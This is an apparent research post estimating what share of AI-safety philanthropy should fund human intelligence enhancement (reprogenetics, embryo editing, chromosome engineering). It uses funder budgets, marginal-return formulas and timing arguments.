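Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organization is on track to give $2 billion across all its causes in 2026 and had already spent more than twice its 2025 total. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to a single AI safety organization, Redwood Research, which is nine times the upper end of the planned budget for SFF's enhancement round.

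The other large funders include Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. Lightcone Commons is a new fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion, all causes | On track for $2 billion, all causes |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $177 million to AI risk by June |
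| SFF | $34 million, of which about $29 million for AI | $14–28 million planned, excluding the themed rounds |
| Macroscopic | Less than a third of its 2026 budget | Up to $100 million, all causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million community fund launched | $1 billion planned, all causes; about $130 million in grants announced by summer |
| Lightcone Commons | None | About $20 million planned for its first round |
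| Long-Term Future Fund | About $6 million in a typical year | In transition |

These rows can't be added up to get a total for AI safety, because several cover other causes and some money passes through more than one funder. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a total of $220 million for 2025. Subtracting Longview's $60 million and SFF's $29 million leaves about $130 million, presumably most of it from Coefficient Giving.

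If that remainder doubled in 2026, in line with Coefficient Giving's overall budget, it would be about $260 million. Adding Longview's first six months and the low end of SFF's plan gives roughly $450 million. The total rises to about $870 million if Longview keeps up its pace all year and the count includes everything from Macroscopic, the high end of SFF's plan, and the OpenAI Foundation's announced grants. A central figure of $600 million seems reasonable, but it could be wrong by a few hundred million either way.

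### Enhancement's share

The table combines 2025 and 2026 because a company may raise money in one year and spend it over several. It counts SFF's enhancement round as $3 million, the middle of the planned range, and other AI safety giving over the two years as $820 million.

| What counts | Total | Share of enhancement and AI safety money combined |
|---|---|---|
| Known donations to the Berkeley Genomics Project | $0.1m | 0.01% |
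| Plus SFF's planned enhancement round | $3.1m | 0.4% |
| Plus Ovelle Bio | $3.8m | 0.5% |
| Plus strong enhancement with other motives | No disclosed amount | Unknown |
| Plus Preventive | $34m | 4% |

The first row is the only one where donors clearly gave the money because of AI risk. If half of SFF's round goes to projects unrelated to strong enhancement, the second total falls to $1.6 million, or about 0.2%. The last total is a minimum because it leaves out Nucleus, Origin and any companies working on lab-made sperm or brain interfaces.

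The 4% is also less comparable with the other figures because it includes private investment in enhancement but only philanthropic spending on AI safety. Including what AI companies spend on safety would reduce enhancement's share.

Tallinn devotes a much larger share of his grants to enhancement than the field does. Ovelle Bio received about 2% of SFF's 2025 total, and the enhancement round is about 10% of the 2026 plan. Enhancement has very little support from other donors, so if Tallinn lost interest, most of the enhancement funding motivated by AI risk would disappear.

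The counting rule also affects how neglected enhancement appears. Suppose each doubling of a field's budget buys the same amount of progress. A new $3 million grant would double the budget of a field that spends $3 million a year, but increase that of a $17 million field by only 18%. The $17 million figure is half the two-year total that includes Preventive. The $3 million figure is right only if the companies' work does nothing for strong enhancement, which is unlikely for research on safer embryo editing.

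### New AI wealth

AI safety donors may soon have much more money. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, as Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

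So far, little of this wealth has become AI safety grants. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits working in local services, the arts and journalism, to help communities explore uses of AI (*Supporting Communities*, OpenAI Foundation, 2026). Anthropic mentions the labor market as a possible use of its fund, and says much of its safety research will stay inside the company.

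PierreChuzeville estimates how much money could reach AI safety, based on donors' assets, when they can sell their shares, how quickly they give money away and which causes they choose. In the central scenario, annual AI safety funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, with about $3.7 billion of the 2028 total coming from Anthropic's founders and $3.2 billion from the OpenAI Foundation.

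The model is a scenario rather than a forecast, and some of its inputs already look wrong. Its 2027 figure is below the $600 million estimated above for 2026. It also values the OpenAI Foundation's pool at $221.5 billion, while Olson values it at $130 billion. If the foundation's giving fell in proportion, the 2028 total would be about $5.5 billion. Anthropic's founders might also be able to sell shares before 2028.

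But by the model's estimates, safety donors would have more money than the field could use. AI safety organizations could responsibly use only $920 million in 2028. About another $20 billion would build up by 2032 because too few people and organizations would be able to spend it. The field would not be able to absorb all the new money each year until 2033.

A surplus would strengthen the case for enhancement. At present, a grant to a stem cell laboratory might take money from an AI safety team that could use it. In 2028, the same money might otherwise sit in a bank account. It would still have some value there, because donors could spend it on better safety projects later.

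With its share held at 0.5%, enhancement would receive about $34 million a year if donors spent the full $6.84 billion, but only $5 million if they spent what the safety field could absorb. But new donors may not keep the share that high. Olson describes White House criticism of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to Anthropic's founders and some of its employees. Donors already attacked for their views may not want to fund designer babies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calls being weird "a cost", although he thinks unpopular causes with strong ethical arguments are a natural use of philanthropy.

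### Gaps that extra money could fill

Benson-Tilsen has published a list of projects he might recommend for SFF's enhancement round. The list reflects his own preferences, and other evaluators may disagree. The last column below is the author's judgement.

| Gap | What a grant could pay for | Who might pay otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive epigenetics | Measuring and correcting the chemical marks that embryos made from lab-grown cells need | Fertility companies, in part |
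| Chromosome engineering | Identifying, sorting and moving individual chromosomes | Hardly anyone |
| Research roadmaps | Detailed plans that identify the obstacles to a complete method | Hardly anyone |
| Ethics and policy | Work on access, misuse and regulation, and on what the public thinks | Universities and governments, in part |

He also wants tests that could detect a real increase in intelligence, which would make adult methods much easier to study. He is looking for evidence about how much adults could gain from brain gene editing, and for ways to deliver the editors. He says he does not know how to speed up the development of brain interfaces, but would consider paying someone to find gaps in the research.

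An ideal application would explain how a method could work, set out the steps to a finished technology, identify the main obstacles and tackle some of them. Benson-Tilsen admits that few projects will do all this. The standard is still useful for other funders, because a laboratory can make good progress on stem cells without bringing strong enhancement much closer.

Some work needs no help from a safety donor. The Berkeley Genomics Project says that companies already work on embryo selection, embryo editing and lab-made eggs, and that large academic fields study genetics and reproduction. It says it mostly doesn't plan to speed these up. It considers the technologies that would come next more neglected, because they are speculative, academics feel pressure to avoid controversy, and funding rules restrict research on human embryos.

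A funder can adjust for this by estimating how much of a grant adds new work:

additional spending = grant × (1 − chance that someone else would have paid)

Suppose embryo screening research has a 90% chance of being funded by someone else, while a chromosome engineering project has a 20% chance. A $1 million grant then adds, on average, $100,000 of screening research or $800,000 of chromosome research. The chromosome project could be several times less promising and still be a better use of the money.

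Embryo editing is harder to judge. Bootstrap Bio's closure shows that profit-seeking investors may not fund ambitious editing, so a donor might have kept useful work going. But Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, says most startups in the field lack scientific credibility. A safety donor may do better to fund an academic lab that publishes its results than to rescue a company that investors have rejected.

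The Berkeley Genomics Project's fundraising page also lists the opposite risk, that there may be little philanthropic money and companies may be unable to reach the goal with products they can sell along the way. Better disease screening would make money, but there may be no buyers for the intermediate steps towards strong enhancement.

### How much the field could use each year

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much money enhancement research could use. Benson-Tilsen says in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (TsviBT, 2025) that making germline engineering work would probably take "much less than a Manhattan project". The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or tens of billions in today's money, so the comparison doesn't help much in setting an annual budget.

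The known projects suggest a much smaller figure for the next few years. Denecke and Korpan estimated that a year of chromosome selection work would cost $1–3 million, and Velychko needed $4 million for a first primate study. Adding five epigenetics laboratories at $1 million each and $1 million for roadmaps and policy would bring the total to $11–13 million if the primate study took one year. The laboratory and policy budgets are rough guesses, but the total is close to the $10 million a year that a $50 million, five-year first stage would require.

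SFF's planned enhancement round would provide about $2 million to $4 million. In 2025, SFF recommended grants averaging about $386,000 to 89 organizations. At that size, the enhancement round would fund only about five to ten projects. Astralis Foundation is offering around $10 million for one AI governance topic through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.

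If enhancement research could use $10 million in its first year and 20% more each year after that, it could use about $74 million over five years. A donor who offered $100 million next year would probably have to fund weak projects, pay for work that companies would do anyway, or wait for more biologists to enter the field. Training grants could help, but new researchers would need several years before they could run their own laboratories.

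The results of SFF's enhancement round will be useful evidence about this limit. If the evaluators turn away strong applications for lack of money, another funder could pay for those projects immediately. If they struggle to spend $2 million well, a larger donor should start with training and roadmaps. Tallinn can increase or reduce a round for his own reasons, so the round's total is not enough evidence by itself. Other funders should ask how many good applications went unfunded and how much money they needed.

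## Turning the estimates into a share of the budget

The central estimate gives the hedge world a probability of 5%, but the share of the budget that should go to enhancement also depends on how much risk the money would remove. At that same probability, a field with $500 million should spend only 1% on enhancement if $5 million were enough to remove all the risk in the hedge world, because further spending would achieve nothing. The right share would be zero if no amount of money could reduce that risk.

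Matching actions to probabilities also does worse in simple games than always choosing the most likely option. If a deck of cards is 95% red, always guessing red will be right 95% of the time. Guessing black 5% of the time, at random, lowers that to 90.5%. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) criticizes a similar proposal for moral uncertainty, in which someone with 20% confidence in a moral theory follows it 20% of the time.

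Grants differ from card guesses because the hundredth grant in a field usually does less good than the first. That can justify giving enhancement some money even when it is the weaker cause.

### Equal good from the next dollar

Suppose the next $1 million would reduce AI risk by 0.008 percentage points if spent on enhancement and by 0.006 points if spent on other safety work. Moving $1 million from other safety work to enhancement would then reduce risk by a further 0.002 points. As more money moves, the gain shrinks, because the best enhancement projects are already funded and the cuts fall on increasingly good safety projects. Moving money stops helping when the next dollar would reduce risk equally in either place.

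In symbols, a field with total budget T that spends x on enhancement wants the largest possible value of B_E(x) + B_O(T − x), where B_E and B_O are the risk reductions from enhancement and from everything else. At the best x, the two marginal values are equal:

B_E′(x) = B_O′(T − x)

Fixed budgets for each cause usually break this rule. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* describes a hypothetical donor with two causes, green and red. The donor's choices in the first year imply that one unit of green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of red. In the second year, green has weaker projects and red has stronger ones, but the budgets stay the same. The donor therefore funds green projects it would have rejected a year earlier and turns down red ones it would have funded. Giving more to green in the first year and more to red in the second would have produced more of both.

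The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set the same budget range for its enhancement, climate change and animal welfare rounds before seeing the applications. Each round has its own evaluators, and an application can compete in only one of them. The range leaves some room to adjust, but a strong enhancement project could still miss out while a weaker climate project gets money, or the reverse.

### The share formula

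The rule gives a simple answer if each doubling of spending adds a fixed benefit. Research may work roughly this way when people can tell which ideas are promising and try those first. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* notes that returns can diminish even faster if ideas vary enormously in how promising they are, though the difference is hard to see over a wide range of effort.

Let b be the benefit of a doubling and x the amount a field spends. The benefit grows as b × log₂(x), so the next dollar adds b ÷ (x ln 2). Setting the two marginal values equal gives b_E ÷ x_E = b_O ÷ x_O, and therefore

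enhancement's share = b_E ÷ (b_E + b_O)

Suppose AI safety donors together have $500 million a year, and that doubling enhancement spending reduces risk by 0.05 points while doubling all other spending reduces it by 2 points. Enhancement's share of the budget is then 0.05 ÷ 2.05, or 2.4%, about $12 million. At that split, another million dollars reduces risk by about 0.006 points whether it goes to enhancement or to other work.

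Both benefits are assumptions, but the first can be compared with the earlier estimates. Those put the benefit of having enhanced people ready a year sooner at 0.02–0.06 points, so 0.05 points per doubling implies that each doubling saves between ten months and two and a half years. The 2-point figure for other work has less support. If the risk of disaster is 25%, as Amodei estimates, it implies that doubling the rest of the field would remove about a twelfth of that risk.

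The fixed benefit per doubling is also a favorable assumption for a small field. Economists often model the speed of research as proportional to effort raised to a power λ, as in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). If benefits follow that curve, the ratio of the two budgets is

x_E ÷ x_O = (b_E ÷ b_O)^(1 ÷ (1 − λ))

Here b_E ÷ b_O is the good done by the next dollar spent on enhancement, relative to the next dollar spent on other work, when both fields are the same size. In the example, this ratio is one to forty.

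| How fast returns diminish | Enhancement's share | Out of $500m |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds a fixed benefit | 2.4% | $12m |
| Ten times the money does twice the good (λ = 0.3) | 0.5% | $2.5m |
| Four times the money does twice the good (λ = 0.5) | 0.06% | $0.3m |

When returns diminish slowly, the better cause stays better for longer and gets nearly all the money. The middle row uses a rough guess from *Worldview Diversification* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. The guess was about causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, with budgets already in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Enhancement's budget is much smaller, so its returns could diminish at a different rate.

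### How the inputs change the answer

Each row below changes one thing in the $500 million example and keeps the fixed benefit per doubling.

| Change | Enhancement, points per doubling | Other work, points per doubling | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 2 | 2.4% | $12m |
| Hedge world has a probability of 0.4% (pessimistic case) | 0.004 | 2 | 0.2% | $1m |
| Hedge world has a probability of 32% (optimistic case) | 0.32 | 2 | 14% | $69m |
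| Only 75% confident that enhanced people would help | 0.025 | 2 | 1.2% | $6m |
| Each doubling saves half as much time | 0.025 | 2 | 1.2% | $6m |
| Other safety work is less useful | 0.05 | 0.5 | 9% | $45m |
| Other safety work is more useful | 0.05 | 5 | 1% | $5m |

Benson-Tilsen's own guess leads to a larger share. In *New cause area*, he says that getting a solution in 40 years instead of 50 is worth "like a percentage point or something", or about 0.1 points for each year sooner. If each doubling of spending brought the solution two years sooner, the share would be 9%.

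He would also lower the figure for other safety work. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* argues that people in a desperate position should "play to their outs", meaning bet on the few routes that could win, however unlikely, rather than on small improvements that would still leave them losing. He thinks alignment is too hard for today's researchers, so solving it quickly isn't one of those routes. But he calls a pause a top priority, and a funder who agreed would still want to spend a lot on treaties and regulation. That funder would mostly cut technical alignment research, and would move only part of the savings to enhancement.

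The inputs are multiplied together, so their errors can compound. If three of them are each too low by a factor of two, the right share is 17% instead of 2.4%. If all three are too high by the same factor, it is 0.3%.

Moderate errors matter little, however. Suppose the field now spends $3 million on enhancement. Raising that to $12 million within the same $500 million budget would reduce risk by a net 0.05 points, about as much as an extra $8 million for other safety work. Stopping at $6 million would achieve around 70% of that reduction, and overshooting to $24 million would achieve about half. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* guesses that Coefficient Giving could develop better methods for comparing causes for less than $10 million. Spending that much wouldn't be worthwhile for one year's decision about enhancement alone, but the methods would also help with many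 other decisions.

### When the right share is zero

The formula never gives zero, because it treats going from $1 to $2 as worth as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. But real projects have minimum sizes. The first primate study of super-SOX, for example, needed $4 million, so a donor whose share comes to $500,000 has to find partners, choose a smaller project or give nothing.

The whole study would cost $4 million. Spent on other safety work, at 0.006 points per million dollars, that money would reduce risk by about 0.024 points. To match that, the study would have to bring forward the arrival of enhanced people by five to fourteen months, depending on the hazard rate.

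Minimum project size matters most for adult enhancement. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but doubts that a smaller one would be faster. If he is right, $12 million a year for adult methods might achieve very little, whereas reprogenetics can use small grants because it builds on large fields that are already progressing on their own.

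The share should also be zero for a donor who can't find good projects, or who thinks enhanced people are as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. Even Benson-Tilsen writes in *New cause area* that he isn't sure enhancement reduces existential risk, though he thinks it will probably help quite a lot.

A fairly small backlash would have the same effect. In the $500 million example, the 0.05-point gain disappears if the extra enhancement grants make the rest of the field's money about 1.6% less effective. Funders with other programs have more to lose. One reader of *New cause area* warned that discussing eugenics damages effective altruism's credibility in global health and undermines members' work in poorer countries.

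Finally, other funders may already cover some or all of the $12 million target. Donors should subtract whatever part of the embryo-editing companies' spending they think brings strong enhancement closer. Counting everything Preventive raised would put current spending above the target, leaving a safety donor no reason to add to it, but that would count too much.

### Whether funders leave the field unbalanced

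Benson-Tilsen thinks funders can all be right about when AGI will arrive and still collectively spend too little on enhancement. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he supposes that everyone correctly expects AGI soon and that each funder pays for the top few projects on its list. Projects that would help in 30 years but not in 10 never make the top few, so nobody funds them, although the best overall portfolio would include some.

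The gap can then sustain itself, because researchers who don't expect funding for slow projects don't propose them, and funders who see no good proposals don't notice that the projects are missing.

Suppose a hundred donors have $5 million each, and all of them correctly believe that other safety work matters forty times as much as enhancement. If they all give only to other safety work, enhancement gets nothing, whereas the formula would give it about $12 million. The donors should compare how much good the next dollar would do in each cause, given what everyone else is doing, rather than how much each cause matters overall.

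Benson-Tilsen asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third person working to speed up enhancement. If each doubling of a field's workforce adds a fixed benefit, one more person's contribution is proportional to that benefit divided by the number of people already there. If a doubling is worth 40 times as much in AI safety as in enhancement, the third person on enhancement does 25 times as much good (1,000 ÷ 40) as the 3,000th person on AI safety. But someone who thinks a doubling is worth 2,000 times as much in AI safety should still choose AI safety. Neglect is therefore a strong argument only for people who already think enhancement is reasonably promising.

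It is less clear that the field consists of many funders who don't look at its total spending. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, so it can see most of the field's spending in its own accounts. If it gives nothing to enhancement, it has more likely considered the idea and decided against it, perhaps because funding it could harm its reputation.

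The field has become less concentrated, though. Longview's $177 million for AI risk in the first half of 2026 is inconsistent with the tenfold gap, and many newly rich AI company staff will become donors. Benson-Tilsen's description may therefore become more accurate over the next few years.

Those donors could also overcorrect. If twenty of them separately noticed a $10 million gap and each filled it, enhancement would receive $200 million, many times what it could use. Announcing plans in advance, as SFF did, lets other donors adjust.

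Benson-Tilsen advocates reprogenetics and is one of SFF's evaluators, so he has an interest in the answer. His argument is good evidence that the share can be too low, but it doesn't establish how large it should be. His conclusion that enhancement should be among the top priorities also depends on his views about AGI and alignment.

### Diversification without fear of failure

A funder who cares only about the expected reduction in risk has no reason to diversify for its own sake because, as Karnofsky points out, a philanthropist has no equivalent of an investor's bankruptcy. People often defend a small share for enhancement as sensible diversification, but that argument doesn't apply to such a funder.

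Diminishing returns are a better reason to split the money. Karnofsky imagines ten worldviews (sets of debatable beliefs that favor different kinds of giving), one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If putting ten times the money into one worldview does only twice the good, giving everything to the best one produces 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while splitting the money evenly produces 5 + 9 = 14.

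With the same returns, giving 53% to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others produces nearly 16 units, more than an even split does. Karnofsky adds that the argument applies only when the options have fairly similar expected value, and that diminishing returns probably can't make up for a difference of several orders of magnitude.

Donors may also diversify because they can't compare the results. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* argues that some moral outlooks share no common scale, so there is no neutral way to weigh animal suffering against human lives. It proposes dividing money according to how credible each outlook seems, even though this won't maximize impact by any one standard.

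That is a weak reason to set money aside for enhancement as AI insurance. Enhancement and alignment research have the same goal, and donors can measure both by how many percentage points they take off AI risk. Donors disagree mainly about facts, such as how hard alignment is and how long a halt could last. A funder who also values healthier children or faster science could reasonably pay for some of the enhancement work from a different budget. Coefficient Giving already treats scientific and technological progress as a separate worldview.

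Karnofsky's idea of a worldview also includes uncertainty about methods, which matters more here. The share formula multiplies several guesses, and a funder may doubt that such calculations are reliable at all. In that case, a small grant would build some knowledge of the field and make it easier to expand funding later. Small donors don't need to do this themselves. Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for them to concentrate on one area, while a funder of its own size should spread its money across several.

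### When money has the most leverage

A funder also has to consider how the value of its work depends on when AI arrives. Forethought's January 2026 note compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if this happens in 2 to 10 years. Researchers and policy experts who can start immediately should focus on the early part of that range, and funders on the later part.

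Money is less useful in the shortest scenario because new organizations and researchers need time to become productive. If automation comes around 2035, donors can expand more gradually. They may also have longer to pay for AI systems that are about as capable as human researchers, and this could absorb far more money than hiring people. The value of that spending depends on whether the systems can be trusted, so it would be lowest in the futures that enhancement is meant to insure against.

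Forethought estimates that, if people avoid a takeover, the future is worth 55–90% more with automation in 2035 than in 2045. The range comes from two contributors, who each multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that people with good values keep enough influence, and that society neither locks in mistakes nor fails to bargain. One got 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other got 0.068 and 0.043. Their 2035 figures differ fourfold, but both contributors rate 2035 well above 2045.

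Enhanced people would start useful work around 2064, nearly two decades after Forethought's latest scenario. If other safety work pays off around 2035 and enhancement gets the 2045 discount, its benefit per doubling falls from 0.05 points to about 0.03. Its share of the budget then drops from 2.4% to between 1.3% and 1.6%, or $6–8 million.

The full discount is probably too large. It assumes that authoritarian influence will grow, which fits a world where AI progress is slow, but a world with a lasting international halt could look very different. Applying the discount only to the half of hedge worlds where AI stays weak gives a share of about 1.9%, or $9–10 million. Forethought also says that a slightly different model could easily have changed its ranking of the scenarios.

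Forethought tentatively concludes that, unlike work on takeover risk, work that improves the future in other ways has the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to arrive. Enhancement could partly be this second kind of work if able people also improved governments and public debate, so a funder who values those benefits should apply a smaller discount.

### Other preparations for a long wait

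Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) lists several ways besides enhancement to prepare for AI arriving late, including founding a research field, building a movement, training students and doing foundational research. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more, which supports part of Benson-Tilsen's argument. But most of Ord's examples produce results much sooner than enhancement would.

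Ord discounts each project by the chance that it finishes too late. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of its value. The other rows below extend this method using his broad forecast for transformative AI.

| Project | Years until it pays off | Value left after the chance of being late |
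|---|---|---|
| Book | 5 | 80% |
| New research field | 10 | About 57% |
| Reprogenetics | 38 | About 25% |

Enhancement is the better choice only if it would do more than three times as much good as the book and more than twice as much as the research field, assuming each arrives in time. It might, if alignment needs people more able than anyone now alive. But a research field also produces useful work as it grows. Ord says AI governance was a new idea when he first heard of it ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners.

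Forethought's examples include outreach to students, support for politicians early in their careers and building up AI safety research in China. The research in China could be especially useful to a supporter of enhancement, because a halt would probably need China's agreement. In the central estimates, doubling the chance that a halt lasts long enough raises the probability of the hedge world from about 5% to 7%. Work on a durable agreement would therefore make enhancement more valuable, and would be worth doing even if enhancement failed.

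A commenter on *Broad timelines* thinks most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because work designed for them usually remains useful if AI arrives later, while work designed for long timelines helps less if AI arrives soon. An alignment method from 2028, for example, might still help researchers in 2060. Enhancement is an extreme case of long-timeline work, because half-finished research on lab-made eggs would be no use against an AI catastrophe in 2030.

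Reducing lead exposure may be a cheaper way to raise intelligence. A reader of *New cause area* claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead in products such as paint, can raise IQ for less than $1 a point. At $1 a point, $12 million could give 6 million children 2 points each. If their average would otherwise be 100, about 1,500 more of them would score above 150, the level that repeated embryo selection might reach. The number would be much smaller if lead had already pulled their average well below 100, and many of the children might never get the schooling to become researchers.

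Benson-Tilsen replied that lead removal should be a high priority if the figure is right, but that the same lead can only be removed once, and that humanity particularly needs more exceptionally able people. His reply is strongest for abilities far above 150, which lead removal would almost never produce. A funder satisfied with more people at 150 should compare the two options directly, especially since lead removal needn't wait for 14 years of research, testing and legal change.

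### The range compared with actual spending

Most reasonable combinations of these inputs put enhancement's share of AI safety money between 0.5% and 5%. The low end fits a funder who accepts Karnofsky's guess about returns, and the high end fits one who thinks the hedge world is twice as likely as in the central estimate. The table converts this range to dollars using the field's estimated 2026 spending of $600 million. Known enhancement funding motivated by AI risk is about $3 million that year.

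| Share | Amount a year | Gap after current spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (pessimistic hedge-world estimate) | $1m | None |
| 0.5% | $3m | None |
| 1% | $6m | $3m |
| 2.4% | $15m | $12m |
| 5% | $30m | $27m |

The field probably couldn't use all the money in the last two rows yet, because the known projects add up to only $11–13 million for the coming year. Those projects could take up to about $10 million of new money, and the rest would have to be spent on training or saved for later.

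Jaan Tallinn plans to devote about 10% of SFF's 2026 grants to enhancement, about four times the 2.4% share. That may not be too much, because the formula applies to the whole field's spending, not to each donor's. If the right total is $15 million and other donors give almost nothing, Tallinn could give several times what he plans without exceeding it. A small donor who accepted the same estimate could reasonably give everything to enhancement until the field reached that total. But if the right total is only $1 million, SFF's planned enhancement grants are already too large.

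A dominant funder's share should be closer to the share for the whole field. If Coefficient Giving spends about $260 million on AI safety in 2026, 2.4% would be around $6 million, which alone would triple the known funding for enhancement.
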